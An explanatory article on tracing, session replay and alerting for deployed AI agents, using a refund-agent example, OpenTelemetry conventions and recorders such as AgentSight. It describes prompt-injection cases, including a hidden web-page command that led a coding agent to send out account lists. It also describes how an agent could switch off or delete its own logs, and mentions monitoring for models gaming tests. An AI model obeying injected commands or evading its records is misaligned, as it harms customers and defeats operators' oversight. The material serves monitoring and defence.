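# Monitoring and session replay for deployed AI agents

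## What are agent dashboards, traces and session replays?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by calling ordinary software tools, such as a customer database search, a command that runs code, or a payment service. The model chooses which tools to use and in what order, so nobody knows in advance exactly how an agent will handle a given task. The operator, the organisation that runs the agent and is responsible for it, therefore usually wants a record of what the agent did. Dashboards, traces and session replays are ways of viewing that record. A dashboard summarises many runs on one screen, a trace shows the events of a single run in order, and a session replay lets a person step through that run.

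### How an agent handles a refund

A hypothetical shop has a customer-service agent that checks orders and issues refunds 10,000 times a day. This is a typical job for an agent. Customer service was the most common main use of agents in LangChain's 2026 survey, *State of Agent Engineering*, at 26.5% of answers. LangChain sells software for building and tracing agents.

A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. The program around the model passes it this message, along with the shop's standing instructions and a list of tools it may call. The model first writes out its reasoning, also called its chain of thought, to work out what it needs. It then writes a request to call a tool, here the order database. The program runs the call and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model keeps reasoning and calling tools in this way until it writes a reply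 to the customer. Most existing agents follow this pattern, called ReAct, according to *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how people keep agents running.

A session is one run of an agent on one task, from the first instruction to the last action. Each model call or tool call within it is a step. A trace is the structured, time-ordered record of a session's steps and of how they nest inside one another, and a span is the entry in it for one timed operation, such as a tool call. Instrumentation is the code that produces these records while the agent runs. For the broken kettle, with invented figures, the trace might look like this:

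| Span | Duration | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Session (contains all the spans below) | 9.4 s | Completed |
| Model call | 1.8 s | Request for the customer's orders |
| Tool call: order database | 0.3 s | Success: a £35 kettle and a £240 coffee machine |
| Model call | 2.1 s | Request for the refund rules |
| Tool call: refund rules | 0.2 s | Success: full refund for faulty goods within 30 days |
| Model call | 1.9 s | Request for a refund of £240 |
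| Tool call: payment service | 0.9 s | Success: £240 to the customer's card |
| Model call | 2.2 s | Message telling the customer that the money is on its way |

### What each tool gives its user

Nobody at the shop can read 10,000 of these a day. A dashboard summarizes them as metrics, which are numbers computed over many sessions or a period of time, such as refunds per hour, the average cost of a session, or the share of tool calls that fail. When a session or a metric meets a condition the staff have set, the system sends an alert, which is a notice to a person or another system. Someone then opens the trace of a suspect session to find out what happened.

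In an August 2026 account of running agents, published by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which looks after open-source infrastructure software, one engineering team wrote that "traces are for debugging, metrics are for alerting". The team found that traces hold too much detail to trigger alerts, while metrics hold too little to explain a fault. With hundreds of sessions a day, the team automatically analyses every finished trace, and people look only at the sessions the analysis flags.

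A replay shows the trace one step at a time, including the model's input, its output, the tool it called and the result. Some monitoring tools can also run part of a session again, which has different uses from replaying it.

How soon people review a session depends on how long it lasts. Runs in *ResearchGym*, a test environment for agents that do AI research, last 12 to 24 hours. *ResearchGym* (2026) describes a live trace that streams each message so that researchers can diagnose a failure as it occurs, and full transcripts for searching and replay afterwards. A refund is over in ten seconds, which is too fast for a person to step in, so the shop has to rely on automatic checks during the session and on people afterwards.

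Automatic checks make mistakes, and three measures describe how often. Recall is the share of bad sessions that a check flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless sessions that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged sessions that are bad. Suppose that 50 of the shop's 10,000 sessions on some day are bad, and a check flags 40 of those along with 199 of the 9,950 harmless ones. Its recall is 80% and its false-alarm rate is 2%, but its precision is only about 17% (40 out of 239), so about five in six flagged sessions are harmless. Even a good check can have low precision when bad sessions are rare, because a small share of the many harmless sessions can outnumber the bad ones it catches.

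### Where the tools came from

Traces and spans come from the engineering of large web services, which consist of many software modules, often built by different teams, and can run on thousands of machines. If a web search is slow, an engineer may not know which modules it passed through, and the cause may be an unrelated program on a shared machine, according to one summary of the paper on Dapper, the tracing system Google built to address this problem. That paper, *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010), made the system public. Dapper gives each request an identifier, which every module passes on, and records each module's work as a span in a tree. Google's clusters came to produce more than a terabyte of trace data a day from only a sample of the traffic, according to High Scalability, a website about large computer systems.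 Sampling is good enough for finding slowness, which tends to recur, but it is less suited to finding a rare error such as a wrong refund, because the system may not have kept that session.

Agent tracing tools adopted this design. *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) describes LangSmith, LangChain's tracing product, as essentially a performance monitor for web services adapted to chains of model calls. The main difference is in the contents of the spans. In a web service, fixed rules largely determine what one module sends to another. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent's trace has a structured skeleton (span types, model names and how spans are nested) but its contents are mostly free text. A simple program can add up the durations in the kettle session, but finding out that the customer was writing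 about the kettle requires reading the message.

Session replay began separately, as a way to record website visits. Software on a site captures a visitor's screen, mouse movements, typing and network traffic, and the site's owner plays the visit back, mostly to see where customers get stuck and sometimes to investigate fraud. Agent session replay records an agent instead of a visitor. Unlike a recording of a website visit, it can include written reasoning, though this may not fully reflect the agent's actual reasons for acting. The record also contains whatever customers typed, so access to it raises privacy concerns.

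### Why error monitoring is not enough

Ordinary software monitoring shows an operator whether a service is up, how fast it responds and whether it returns errors. The kettle session does well on all three. The database responded, the payment went through, and the session took under ten seconds. But the agent refunded a £240 coffee machine when the customer had complained about a £35 kettle.

Wang, Pei and colleagues give two similar examples. In one, a patient asks a medical scheduling agent to move an appointment but keep the old slot until a new one is confirmed. The agent cancels the old slot first and then can't find a new one. Every tool call returns a success code, and the only fault is their order. In the other, an agent that handles staff expenses mistakes a "sightseeing tour" for a conference activity and pays the claim. Its trace shows the normal path from receipt to payment, so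 checking the sequence of steps wouldn't catch the error either.

Conventional programs often stop when something goes wrong, which signals the failure, but agents tend to carry on. *XAgen* (2025), a paper on a debugging tool, reports interviews with 12 practitioners at one multinational organisation, one of whom said of a failing agent that "it will basically keep doing it, even though nothing went right". This sample is too small and narrow to establish how common the problem is, but the CNCF account also describes agents that loop, run up costs and produce plausible work that is subtly wrong.

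An operator who checks only the final outcome may find a mistake too late to fully undo it. Wang, Pei and colleagues built 32 small tasks, including a refund task with two order records, and ran each three times. In 72 of the 96 runs, they deliberately altered one of the agent's decisions, for instance so that it picked the other order. Every change to an order left a permanent mark, so a later correction could fix the order's status but could not remove the mark. A run passed only if it ended in the right state and avoided unsafe operations along the way.

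Without any intervention, 25% of runs passed. When a repair step followed a failed final check, 99% of runs ended in the right state, but the share of runs free of unsafe operations stayed at 50%. That share rose to 87.5% when a detector followed the whole run and could interrupt it. The detector caught all 72 faulty runs and flagged none of the 24 clean ones. Operators shouldn't expect the same accuracy with real customers, because the researchers planted the faults themselves in small, tidy workflows. The gap between 99% and 50% is the more useful result, because it shows that a final state can look right after a harmful action, in which case operators can find the harm only in the record of the steps.

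### Who watches, and for what

At the shop, the developers who built the agent want to know why a session failed, took too long or cost too much. They typically find that the agent called the same tool repeatedly because it was making no progress. The engineers in the CNCF account treat a sudden rise in cost as their earliest warning, because the cause was almost always a bug.

Security staff look for actions outside the agent's permissions. One possible cause is prompt injection, in which a customer's message or a web page contains text that the model treats as an instruction, such as a request to send a refund to a different account. To trace a prompt injection, security staff need the exact text that the model read before it acted.

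Finance and compliance staff care mainly that each payment matches an order, follows a rule and, above some amount, has a person's approval. They may have to prove this to an auditor months later. A developer studying how the agent works can often learn enough from a sample of sessions, but an auditor who asks about one refund needs the record of that refund.

AI companies also monitor their own models when they use them internally as agents to write code and run experiments. They look for some of the same things, and also for signs that a model is getting around a restriction or gaming a test. Much of the most detailed public evidence on monitoring comes from this internal use, but it may not apply to customers' products. Monitoring a coding agent that works for hours with wide access to a company's computers is very different from monitoring an agent that handles refunds with three tools.

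Of these groups, the builders usually decide what the instrumentation records, and audits are not their main concern. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked people with deployed agents to rank their challenges. Of the 29 who answered, 38% ranked technical performance first, 17% compliance and user trust, and 3% (one person) transparency and governance.

### How many operators trace their agents

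There is no good independent figure. The study by Pan and colleagues is the most careful look at agents in real use, with 20 in-depth interviews and survey answers on 86 systems in production or pilot, all collected from April to November 2025, but its questionnaire did not ask about tracing. The researchers did find that people supervised their agents closely. About 68% of the systems ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% of the 31 respondents who answered a question about evaluation relied on people to judge the output. Fifteen of the 20 teams interviewed had no benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with known answers) and relied instead on user feedback, comparisons between versions and monitoring of the live system. The researchers recruited respondents largely through professional networks and events about agents, and they advise against reading the percentages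 as fixed estimates of prevalence.

The figures on tracing come from a LangChain survey, which collected 1,340 responses in late November and early December 2025. Of the respondents, 89% reported some form of observability (the ability to see what a running system is doing), and 62% had tracing detailed enough to inspect individual steps and tool calls. Among those with agents in production, the shares were 94% and 71.5%. LangChain sells a tracing tool, 63% of its respondents worked in technology, and people who answer such a survey probably trace more than most, so 62% to 72% is better treated as an upper limit than as an average. Checking activity as it comes in was less common than recording it. Only 37% of respondents ran evaluations on live activity, as did 45% of those with agents in production.

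A later survey, *Agents on a leash* (2026), came from Stack Overflow, which has less of a stake in tracing. It covered 1,100 developers and other professionals in late April 2026, and 63% said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot. Sentry, which began as an error tracker for ordinary software, was the most used tool for monitoring agents. The respondents were mostly people using agents in their own work, so the results are weak evidence about companies that run thousands of unattended sessions. The share using agents at work had risen from 31% to 59% in about a year, which is a reason to treat any figure from 2025 as dated.

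Operators that buy a finished agent can see only what the seller lets them see. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 widely used agent products as of the end of 2025. Ten offered detailed traces of actions with visible reasoning, and six showed only a summary of the reasoning. Twelve either had no usage monitoring or only notified users when they hit a limit. For many of the business products, the documentation does not make clear whether customers can monitor individual runs, so some may offer more monitoring than it describes.

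## What is recorded while an agent runs, and who may see it?

The trace of the kettle refund contained only what the shop's developers had arranged to record. They could have put the recorder inside the agent's own code, at a gateway that carries all its model calls, or in the operating system of the machine it runs on. The same session leaves a different record in each place, and none is complete.

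### Three places to put the recorder

Instrumentation inside the agent's code adds a few lines around every model call and tool call to record the start time, the result and the end time. It can also record the customer's message, the standing instructions, the tool the model selected and the details it supplied, since the program has access to all of these when it makes the call. Approvals can be recorded too. In the Agent SDK, Anthropic's kit for building agents on its Claude models, the timed record of a tool call, called a span, contains one span for the wait for permission and another for the execution.

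Some frameworks (ready-made libraries for building agents) now produce these spans themselves. Groves (2026), an engineer at the monitoring software vendor Datadog, names Microsoft Agent Framework and Pydantic AI as examples in *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*. For other frameworks, someone has to write the instrumentation code and repair it whenever the framework changes. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes tests in which a team of AI agents writes this code and engineers review it.

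Recording built into an agent's code captures only what that code does directly. If the agent runs a script that starts other programs, the trace has one entry for the script, with whatever text it printed, and no separate entries for the other programs.

A gateway is a server that forwards model calls to the companies that provide the models. Organisations often use one to hold their access keys and limit spending in a single place. It can record every call it forwards without any change to the agents, including which model the agent requested, which one answered, how long the answer took, and how much text went each way. In the usual design, each model call also includes the results of earlier tool calls, so a gateway at the shop could show that the model requested a £240 refund and later received a result saying the payment had succeeded. The gateway could not confirm the payment, because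 it would have only the agent program's report of it. Wang (2026) writes in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that a gateway misses planning and searches inside the application, local tool calls, and any model call that takes another route. This admission is credible because Wang writes for TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway.

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) records agents from within the Linux operating system. It uses eBPF, which runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel, the core of the system. One program attaches to the encryption library and copies the agent's exchange with the model in readable form. Another logs the programs the agent starts, the files it opens and the network connections it makes.

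AgentSight then infers which model reply led to each action. It tracks which process started which, so a program that a script started still counts as the agent's. It looks for actions within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a reply and compares file names, addresses and commands in the reply with those in the action. A monitor model, an AI model that reads other models' sessions and flags suspect ones, then reads the combined record.

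In one test of AgentSight, researchers told a coding agent to download and build a project. The project's instructions led to a web page with a hidden command, disguised as a build step, to send the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight captured the whole sequence, from fetching the page to sending the file, in 521 events and merged them into 37. The monitor model flagged the actions as not fitting the task. A detection rate can't be estimated from this one staged attack. The evidence on slowdown is stronger, though still limited. On three coding tasks, each run three times with the recorder and three times without, AgentSight slowed the agent by 0.4% to 4.9%, or 2.9% on average.

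Recording at this level suits a coding agent, which can do almost anything on its machine. It would add little at the shop, where the harmful step happens on the payment company's computers and the local machine shows only a network connection. The technique has become easier to obtain because OpenTelemetry released version 1.0 of its eBPF instrumentation in 2026. However, that is a general tool and does not match replies to actions as AgentSight does.

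Operators that rent an agent running on a vendor's machines can't install a recorder in its code or operating system, so they depend on what the vendor exports. Smith (2026) reported in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* that Anthropic opened a public beta of such exports in October 2026, covering its hosted agents and direct calls to its models. Salesforce's *Export Agentforce Session Tracing Data (Beta)* describes a similar beta for its Agentforce agents, in which a customer supplies a session's identifier and receives its spans.

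### Keeping the agent away from its own record

An investigator can't rely on a record that the agent was able to edit. Even an agent with no intent to deceive may delete old logs when asked to free disk space, or switch off instrumentation that is slowing a program it was asked to fix. An attacker may also use prompt injection to tell the agent to do the same to hide an attack.

Such a gap can arise in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It ignores settings in a project's folder that would turn recording on, redirect it or add content to it, which stops a malicious project from harvesting data. But a project's settings can still turn off one kind of record, such as the logs, unless the operator has fixed that setting centrally or in the environment that starts the program. A coding agent edits files in these folders, so it could in principle turn off recording for later sessions.

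The basic defence is to send each entry to another machine as soon as possible, using a credential that can add entries but cannot read, change or delete them. The operator can also chain the entries with hashes, which are short codes computed from data. In practice, any change to the data changes its hash. If each entry's hash covers both that entry and the previous hash, so that h(n) = H(h(n−1), entry n), an edit to entry 40 makes every hash from there onward wrong. Someone who can rewrite the whole log can also recompute all the hashes, so the operator has to keep the latest one somewhere else. Chaining also can't reveal an action that nobody recorded.

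AgentSight records at the operating-system level, which protects the log only if the agent runs with fewer rights than the recorder. An agent with administrator rights could stop the recorder, just as a human administrator could. Zheng and colleagues describe the boundaries where AgentSight records as tamper-proof, which is too strong for an agent with those rights.

Records also disappear by accident. Anthropic's Agent SDK sends traces in batches, every five seconds by default. If something kills the process, the waiting batch is lost. If the receiving server is unreachable, the agent keeps running and the records are dropped without raising an error in the application, though developers can switch on error messages for this. A stricter operator could make the agent fail closed, so that it refuses all requests while the controlling system is down. That would be excessive for a question about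 opening hours but reasonable for refunds. A simpler safeguard is to compare counts. If the payment company lists 412 refunds for a day and the traces contain 409, three refunds were not recorded.

### A common format for the record

Early agent tracing tools each invented their own names for the same facts, so a record from one was hard to read in another. OpenTelemetry, a project of the CNCF, sets common formats for software traces, metrics and logs, and it has drafted a set of names for generative AI. Three types of span record most of what an agent does. The table lists their main attributes (the labelled facts attached to a span), drawn from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*.

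| Span | What it covers | Main attributes | Content, only if switched on |
|---|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent` | One run of an agent or sub-agent | Agent name, ID and version; conversation ID; token counts | Standing instructions; messages in and out |
| `chat` | One model call | Provider; model requested and model that answered; token counts; why the model stopped | Standing instructions; messages in and out; list of tools |
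| `execute_tool` | One tool call | Tool name; call ID; type of error, if any | Arguments and result |

Tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, by which model providers measure and charge for use.

The last column greatly affects what operators can find out. OpenTelemetry advises against recording content by default, because it is sensitive and bulky, may fall under privacy rules, and may need different access rights from ordinary operating data. Anthropic's and Docker's agent tools follow the same default. In the kettle session, the £240 amount is an argument of the refund call. If the shop never changed the default, its trace would show that the agent called the refund tool and that the call succeeded, but not the amount, order or item, so nobody could discover the mistake from the trace.

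Operators who need to record content can put the text directly on the spans, which OpenTelemetry considers best suited to test systems or to storage that meets the privacy rules. For sensitive data in live systems, it recommends storing the text elsewhere and putting only a reference on the span. Engineers can then look at timings without being able to read customers' messages.

These conventions are not stable. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* gives their status as "Development", and OpenTelemetry's notice *Moved* directs readers to a separate repository. Wang found no official release there as of 21 August, and Holloran (2026), in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*, found everything in the repository still marked as Development on 4 December. Shah (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions*, reported that the project had made the conventions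 stable in June 2026. That mistake may have arisen from the move to the separate repository, which Wang dates to June.

Providers charge different rates for text they have stored from an earlier call, and the name for tokens written to that store has already changed, from `cache_creation` in the earlier pages to `cache_write` in Holloran's December account. A dashboard set to read the old name will miss tokens recorded under the new one. Groves warns that such mismatches show up as zeros, with no error message.

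Even when a field's name stays the same, its meaning can differ between companies. Under the conventions, the input token count should include stored tokens. Holloran explains that OpenAI includes them, but Anthropic counts only new tokens as input and lists stored ones separately. If 9,000 of a prompt's 10,000 tokens come from storage, copying each company's figure gives 10,000 for OpenAI and 1,000 for Anthropic. The instrumentation has to add Anthropic's counts together before the record reaches a dashboard.

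Groves also ranked more than a dozen tools and frameworks by how closely they follow the conventions. The ranking is openly personal, but the faults Groves reports are specific enough to check. Spring AI sent every number as text. OpenLIT attached tool calls to the parent span as notes instead of giving each call its own span. Langfuse and OpenInference replaced the standard names with their own. Groves advises operators to inspect the raw records rather than trust a claim of compatibility.

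### One refund as six spans

Suppose the shop now divides the work. A customer-service agent talks to the customer and passes refunds to a payments sub-agent. The program supplies the customer's orders with the first message, so no separate lookup is necessary. With invented figures, the trace would look like this:

| Span ID | Parent | Span | Start | Duration | Tokens in / out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
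| a1 | none | `invoke_agent` customer-service | 0.0 s | 8.0 s | |
| a2 | a1 | `chat`: passes the refund to the sub-agent | 0.0 s | 1.9 s | 2,300 / 120 |
| a3 | a1 | `invoke_agent` payments | 1.9 s | 3.9 s | |
| a4 | a3 | `chat`: asks for a refund of £240 | 1.9 s | 2.8 s | 1,100 / 80 |
| a5 | a3 | `execute_tool` issue_refund | 4.7 s | 1.1 s | |
| a6 | a1 | `chat`: tells the customer | 5.8 s | 2.2 s | 2,500 / 60 |

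All six spans also carry the same trace ID. When the customer-service agent calls the sub-agent, it passes along that trace ID and the ID of its current span. The sub-agent's instrumentation copies the trace ID into its own spans and records the span ID as the parent. Dapper linked the modules of a web search this way, and a public web standard, W3C Trace Context, now defines the format. Anthropic's Agent SDK passes both IDs to the agent's process and to every command the agent runs, so a program that produces its own spans can attach them at the right point in the trace.

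If the customer-service agent doesn't pass on the IDs, spans a3 to a5 arrive as a separate trace. The first trace then has an unexplained gap of 3.9 seconds and shows 4,800 input tokens instead of 5,900. The second shows a £240 refund but not the complaint that prompted it. An investigator has to match the two traces by time, which is hard at 10,000 sessions a day because about seven begin every minute. Groves notes that a single component that doesn't follow the conventions can break the whole chain.

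A session or conversation ID helps to repair such breaks. According to Anthropic's *Configure a custom OpenTelemetry collector*, a guide to recording its add-ins for Microsoft Office, each uploaded file gets its own trace ID, so an auditor has to compare session IDs and times to find out which request a file belonged to. Developers may also have to add each customer's ID themselves. By default, Anthropic's Agent SDK labels records with the account the application uses to reach Claude, which is the same for all of the application's users. Without a customer ID, the log will show that the shop issued a refund but not which customer was involved.

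### Keeping a sample

Storage costs money, so operators with heavy traffic often keep only some traces. The simplest method is to choose which to keep as each session starts, using only the information available then. This is why OpenTelemetry calls for instrumentation to supply the model, provider and operation type when a span begins. Choosing at the start can't favour sessions that go wrong later. Tail sampling waits until the session ends, so it can keep all the slow, expensive or failed ones. However, the system must hold every span until then, which is easy for an eight-second refund and harder for a research agent that runs all day.

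A typical tail-sampling rule might keep every session with an error and 10% of those that apparently succeeded. The kettle session raised no error, so the system has a 90% chance of discarding it. If the shop has 50 bad sessions in a day and none raises an error, it can expect to keep about five. When the same silent fault hits n customers, the chance that the shop keeps none of their sessions is 0.9ⁿ, or 35% for ten customers. The fault would have to hit 29 customers before the shop had a 95% chance of keeping at least one example. If a broken chain splits a trace in two and the system samples each half independently at 10%, it keeps both halves only 1% of the time.

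A better rule for the shop would depend on what the agent did. For example, it could keep every session in which the agent called the refund tool and sample those in which it only answered a question. This works even when content recording is switched off, because the basic record includes the tool's name. Any automatic check should also run before sampling. The engineering team in the CNCF account analyses every finished trace, and would miss most silent faults if it analysed only the tenth that it stores.

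Sampling can also lead an operator to underestimate how much personal data it holds. When a program stores content separately from its traces, OpenTelemetry recommends storing that content whether or not the sampler keeps the span. This is useful for audits, but an operator that thinks it keeps a tenth of its conversations may have the text of all of them.

### What the recordings expose

A trace that records content holds names, addresses and purchases, because customers type them and databases return them. It can also hold passwords. If a coding agent prints a configuration file while debugging, the trace records any access keys in the file, and anyone who can read the trace can use them. A recorder like AgentSight, which copies messages in readable form, needs at least as much protection as the systems it monitors.

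Website session replay raised this problem years earlier. In November 2017 Englehardt, Acar and Narayanan of Princeton University published *No Boundaries*, a study of scripts from seven session-replay companies. They found evidence of recording on 482 of the 50,000 most visited websites. The scripts sent what visitors typed to the replay companies, sometimes before the visitor submitted it.

The replay companies offered redaction, the removal or masking of sensitive details, but it missed some of them. Their scripts automatically left out password fields, but they recorded passwords from some mobile login forms that used an ordinary text field so that the user could see the password. Website owners had to mark other sensitive items by hand. The pharmacy chain Walgreens did so extensively, yet names, medical conditions and prescriptions still reached the replay company. Full card details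 entered on the clothing site Bonobos were also sent to a replay company.

Redaction is harder for agents than for web forms, which have separate fields for different kinds of information. A customer who writes to the kettle agent may put a card number, a home address and an account of an illness into one sentence. A program can find the card number by its pattern, but descriptions of illness follow no fixed pattern. A model that classifies text by meaning can find some of them, but it will miss others and remove some harmless text.

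Operators can redact records in the agent's code, before anything leaves the machine, or in a collector, a program that receives records and forwards them to storage. Honeycomb's *OpenTelemetry Collector Configuration for LLM Observability* (2026), from another seller of monitoring tools, describes redaction in the collector. One set of rules there can cover many agents, but the raw text reaches the collector before it is redacted. TrueFoundry's gateway can leave out named content fields when it exports a trace, but Wang warns that operators still need to check the other fields. An error message, for example, may repeat the customer's address.

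Redaction also destroys evidence. If the shop masks every order number, nobody can tell that the agent refunded the wrong order. One compromise is to replace each sensitive value with a code that stays the same throughout the session. An investigator can then see that the agent refunded a different order from the one in the complaint, without learning either number. A few authorised people could hold the key that turns codes back into values.

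### Who gets to read them

Restricting who may open a recording protects sensitive text without having to recognise every instance of it. In its Console, the website where customers manage their agents, Anthropic lets only developers and administrators open the detailed view of a session. This is a sensible default, but it shuts out compliance officers without developer accounts and lets every developer read customers' messages. A shop could instead let engineers see the structure of all traces, but require anyone who wants to read the content to give a reason, which is logged.

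The seller and the buyer of an agent may hold different records of the same session. With the Office add-ins, Anthropic filters sensitive details out of the data it collects for itself, while a business customer that runs its own collector receives prompts, tool inputs and results, and the addresses of documents. Anthropic describes the customer's version as a complete, ordered transcript. The sequence is complete, but the transcript leaves out the text of Claude's replies, gives all tools from outside connectors the same name, and by default cuts each prompt, tool input and tool result at 4,000 characters. An instruction that an attacker had hidden on page ten of a document might fall past that limit and not be recorded. Raising the limit is risky because some storage systems drop spans that are too large.

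Some contracts forbid keeping the text. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer certain business customers "zero data retention", under which the provider does not store prompts or the model's answers after responding. The provider can still run automatic checks while it handles a request, but it has no transcript to review if somebody later reports harm, so the operator's own trace may be the only one. If the operator's clients also forbid storing the text, the operator can run its checks in memory and keep only the result, along with times, tool names and perhaps a hash of the text. The operator could later use the hash to confirm that a client's copy was genuine, but not to reconstruct the session.

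### Duties to keep logs

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation bars organisations from keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires, but the EU AI Act will require some of them to keep logs for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, but not ordinary refund agents.

Article 12 of the Act requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and follow how it operates. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs it controls. Article 26 requires the same of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, and separately requires human oversight. The provider and deployer must each keep their logs for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least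 six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU's Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that forms part of regulated products such as lifts, so operators still have time to decide what their agents record.

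The Act leaves much of that choice open. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, Article 12 lists minimum contents: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it. For other high-risk systems, it sets out what the logs should make possible but lists no fields, so it does not clearly require the full text of every conversation. A bank might comply by keeping a structured record of each decision and deleting the conversation itself much sooner. It is uncertain whether regulators will accept a log without the text that the model read, because that text is often the only way to find out what went wrong with an agent.

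A deployer that rents an agent and receives only summaries may have very little of the log "under its control", in which case most of the duty falls on the provider. If the contract also bars the provider from keeping the text, the two companies need to agree, before the agent starts work, on who will hold a usable record.

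## How does a dashboard decide that something is wrong?

A dashboard can raise an alert when a value crosses a fixed limit, behaviour departs from normal, a sequence of steps is unlikely, or a monitor model gives a bad score. Each method catches some faults and misses others.

### What a dashboard tracks

Most agent dashboards start with the same measures as ordinary software monitoring. Grafana Labs' *Agent Observability FAQ*, an October 2026 guide to the company's own product, lists response time, errors, token use and cost. The engineers in the CNCF account also track signs of faults typical of agents. The table applies their signals to the shop, using invented figures, and adds a last row from network security.

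| Signal | What the shop might see | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a session against the rolling average | A refund that usually costs 4p costs 60p | A loop, or a growing pile of text that the model rereads at every step |
| Identical tool calls in a row | Nine searches for the same order | A loop, before it becomes expensive |
| Error rate of each model and tool | 12% of calls to the order database fail | An outage at a supplier, or a bug in one agent |
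| Time spent waiting for approval | Large refunds wait three hours for a manager | Agents stuck behind an absent approver |
| Daily token use against budget | 70% of the budget has gone by 10 am | Overspending spread over many sessions |
| Growth of the log | The log grows five times faster than usual | An agent taking far more actions than its tasks need |
| Destinations and permissions | A connection to an unfamiliar address, or a request for staff records | A hijacked agent, a data leak or misuse of the machine |

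A rolling average is the mean over a recent period, such as the last 30 days, and it changes as new sessions arrive.

Metrics usually cover a whole agent or tool. The CNCF engineers warn against labelling them with session IDs, because the system then keeps a separate series of numbers for each session. Thousands of sessions a day can crash it. An alert might therefore show that 12% of database calls failed between 2 and 3 pm, and an engineer would have to search that hour's traces to find the sessions involved.

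Some operators may prefer a single number. *ADE-PRF* (Liu, 2026) combined 20 signals into a health score out of 100 and predicted it eight hours ahead. The prediction was within 10 points of the later score 99.65% of the time. But the 15-day trial included only two periods of degradation, so this result mostly reflects quiet periods and is weak evidence that the score would warn of a failure.

### Fixed limits

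Suppose the shop sets an alert for any refund above £200, any second refund in one session, and any tool call repeated three times in a row. The kettle session triggers the first rule because the agent refunded £240, but so does every proper refund of a £240 coffee machine. If the agent had wrongly refunded a £90 toaster, nobody would have received an alert.

Fixed limits are easy to explain, work from the first day, and act fast enough to stop an agent. The CNCF engineers found that a tight loop can use up a budget in seconds, before an alert reaches anyone. Their program therefore caps the number of steps and blocks identical consecutive calls, and they use alerts for slower faults. Spending rules can also block a payment.

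A fixed rule works best when the fault has a fixed form. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Uber uses to monitor its employees' AI agents, which run in coding tools such as Cursor and Claude Code. One part of the system blocks prompts containing text that looks like a password or access key before they reach the agent. Of the 212 different strings it flagged, 206 were real credentials, a precision of 97.2%, though precision doesn't measure how many credentials it missed. Li and colleagues also found that such simple checks fail when detecting an attack requires understanding what a tool does or what the company allows.

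People who know a limit can stay below it. A dishonest customer could make five claims of £190 in five sessions. Limits also go out of date as prices and products change.

### Departures from normal behaviour

Instead of choosing a limit by hand, the shop can measure what is normal and flag whatever is far from it. The usual measure is the z-score:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the new value, μ is the average of past values, and σ is their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread around the average. If refund sessions cost 4p on average with a standard deviation of 1p, a session that loops and costs 9p has a z-score of (9 − 4) / 1 = 5.

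The kettle session cost a normal amount to run, so its z-score for cost is near zero. Its £240 refund stands out more. If refunds average £60 with a standard deviation of £45, the refund's z-score is (240 − 60) / 45 = 4. But the mistake wouldn't show up against a more precise baseline of coffee machine refunds, because £240 is normal for those.

The operator still has to choose how large a z-score triggers an alert. In data that follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, about 95% of values lie within two standard deviations of the average and 99.7% within three (Beznosov, 2012, *Intrusion Detection*, university lecture slides). With a threshold of three, the shop would flag about 30 of its 10,000 daily sessions even if nothing was wrong. With the same threshold on 20 unrelated measures, it would flag nearly 600. Beznosov warns that the data may not follow a normal distribution. Costs and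 refunds usually don't, because most are small and a few are very large, so the number of false alerts could be higher.

An alert based on a rolling baseline can miss slow drift. If a fault makes sessions 1% more expensive every day, the cost doubles after 70 days, but on any one day it is only about 16% above the average of the previous 30 days. An alert set at twice the rolling average would never fire. *From Noise to Signal* (2026), a study of security logs, also notes that odd behaviour becomes part of the baseline if it lasts long enough. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), a paper on detecting computer break-ins, notes that an attacker may deliberately teach such a system to treat illegitimate activity as ordinary. The shop can reduce the risk by also comparing each week with a fixed reference period, such as the agent's first month.

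A new but legitimate task can cause a false alarm. If a manufacturer recalls a kettle, refunds may rise tenfold overnight, and the dashboard will flag a day of correct work as abnormal. Changes to the agent itself can have the same effect. Grafana Labs warns that a small change to an agent's instructions can alter its behaviour as much as new code, and its product starts a new version of the agent whenever the instructions change. An operator could also start a new baseline for each version, but that baseline would have little data at first, and any fault that arrived with the new version would count as normal.

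### Unusual sequences of steps

A session can have a normal cost and length but an unusual order of steps. A Markov model, one of the simplest tools for finding such sessions, estimates from past sessions how often each step follows another. Suppose that after looking up an order, the shop's agent checks the refund rules 95% of the time, replies to the customer 4.9% of the time, and issues a refund immediately 0.1% of the time. The model multiplies the probabilities of all the steps in a session and flags the session if the result is unusually low for a session of that length. It would flag a session in which the agent issued a refund without checking the rules.

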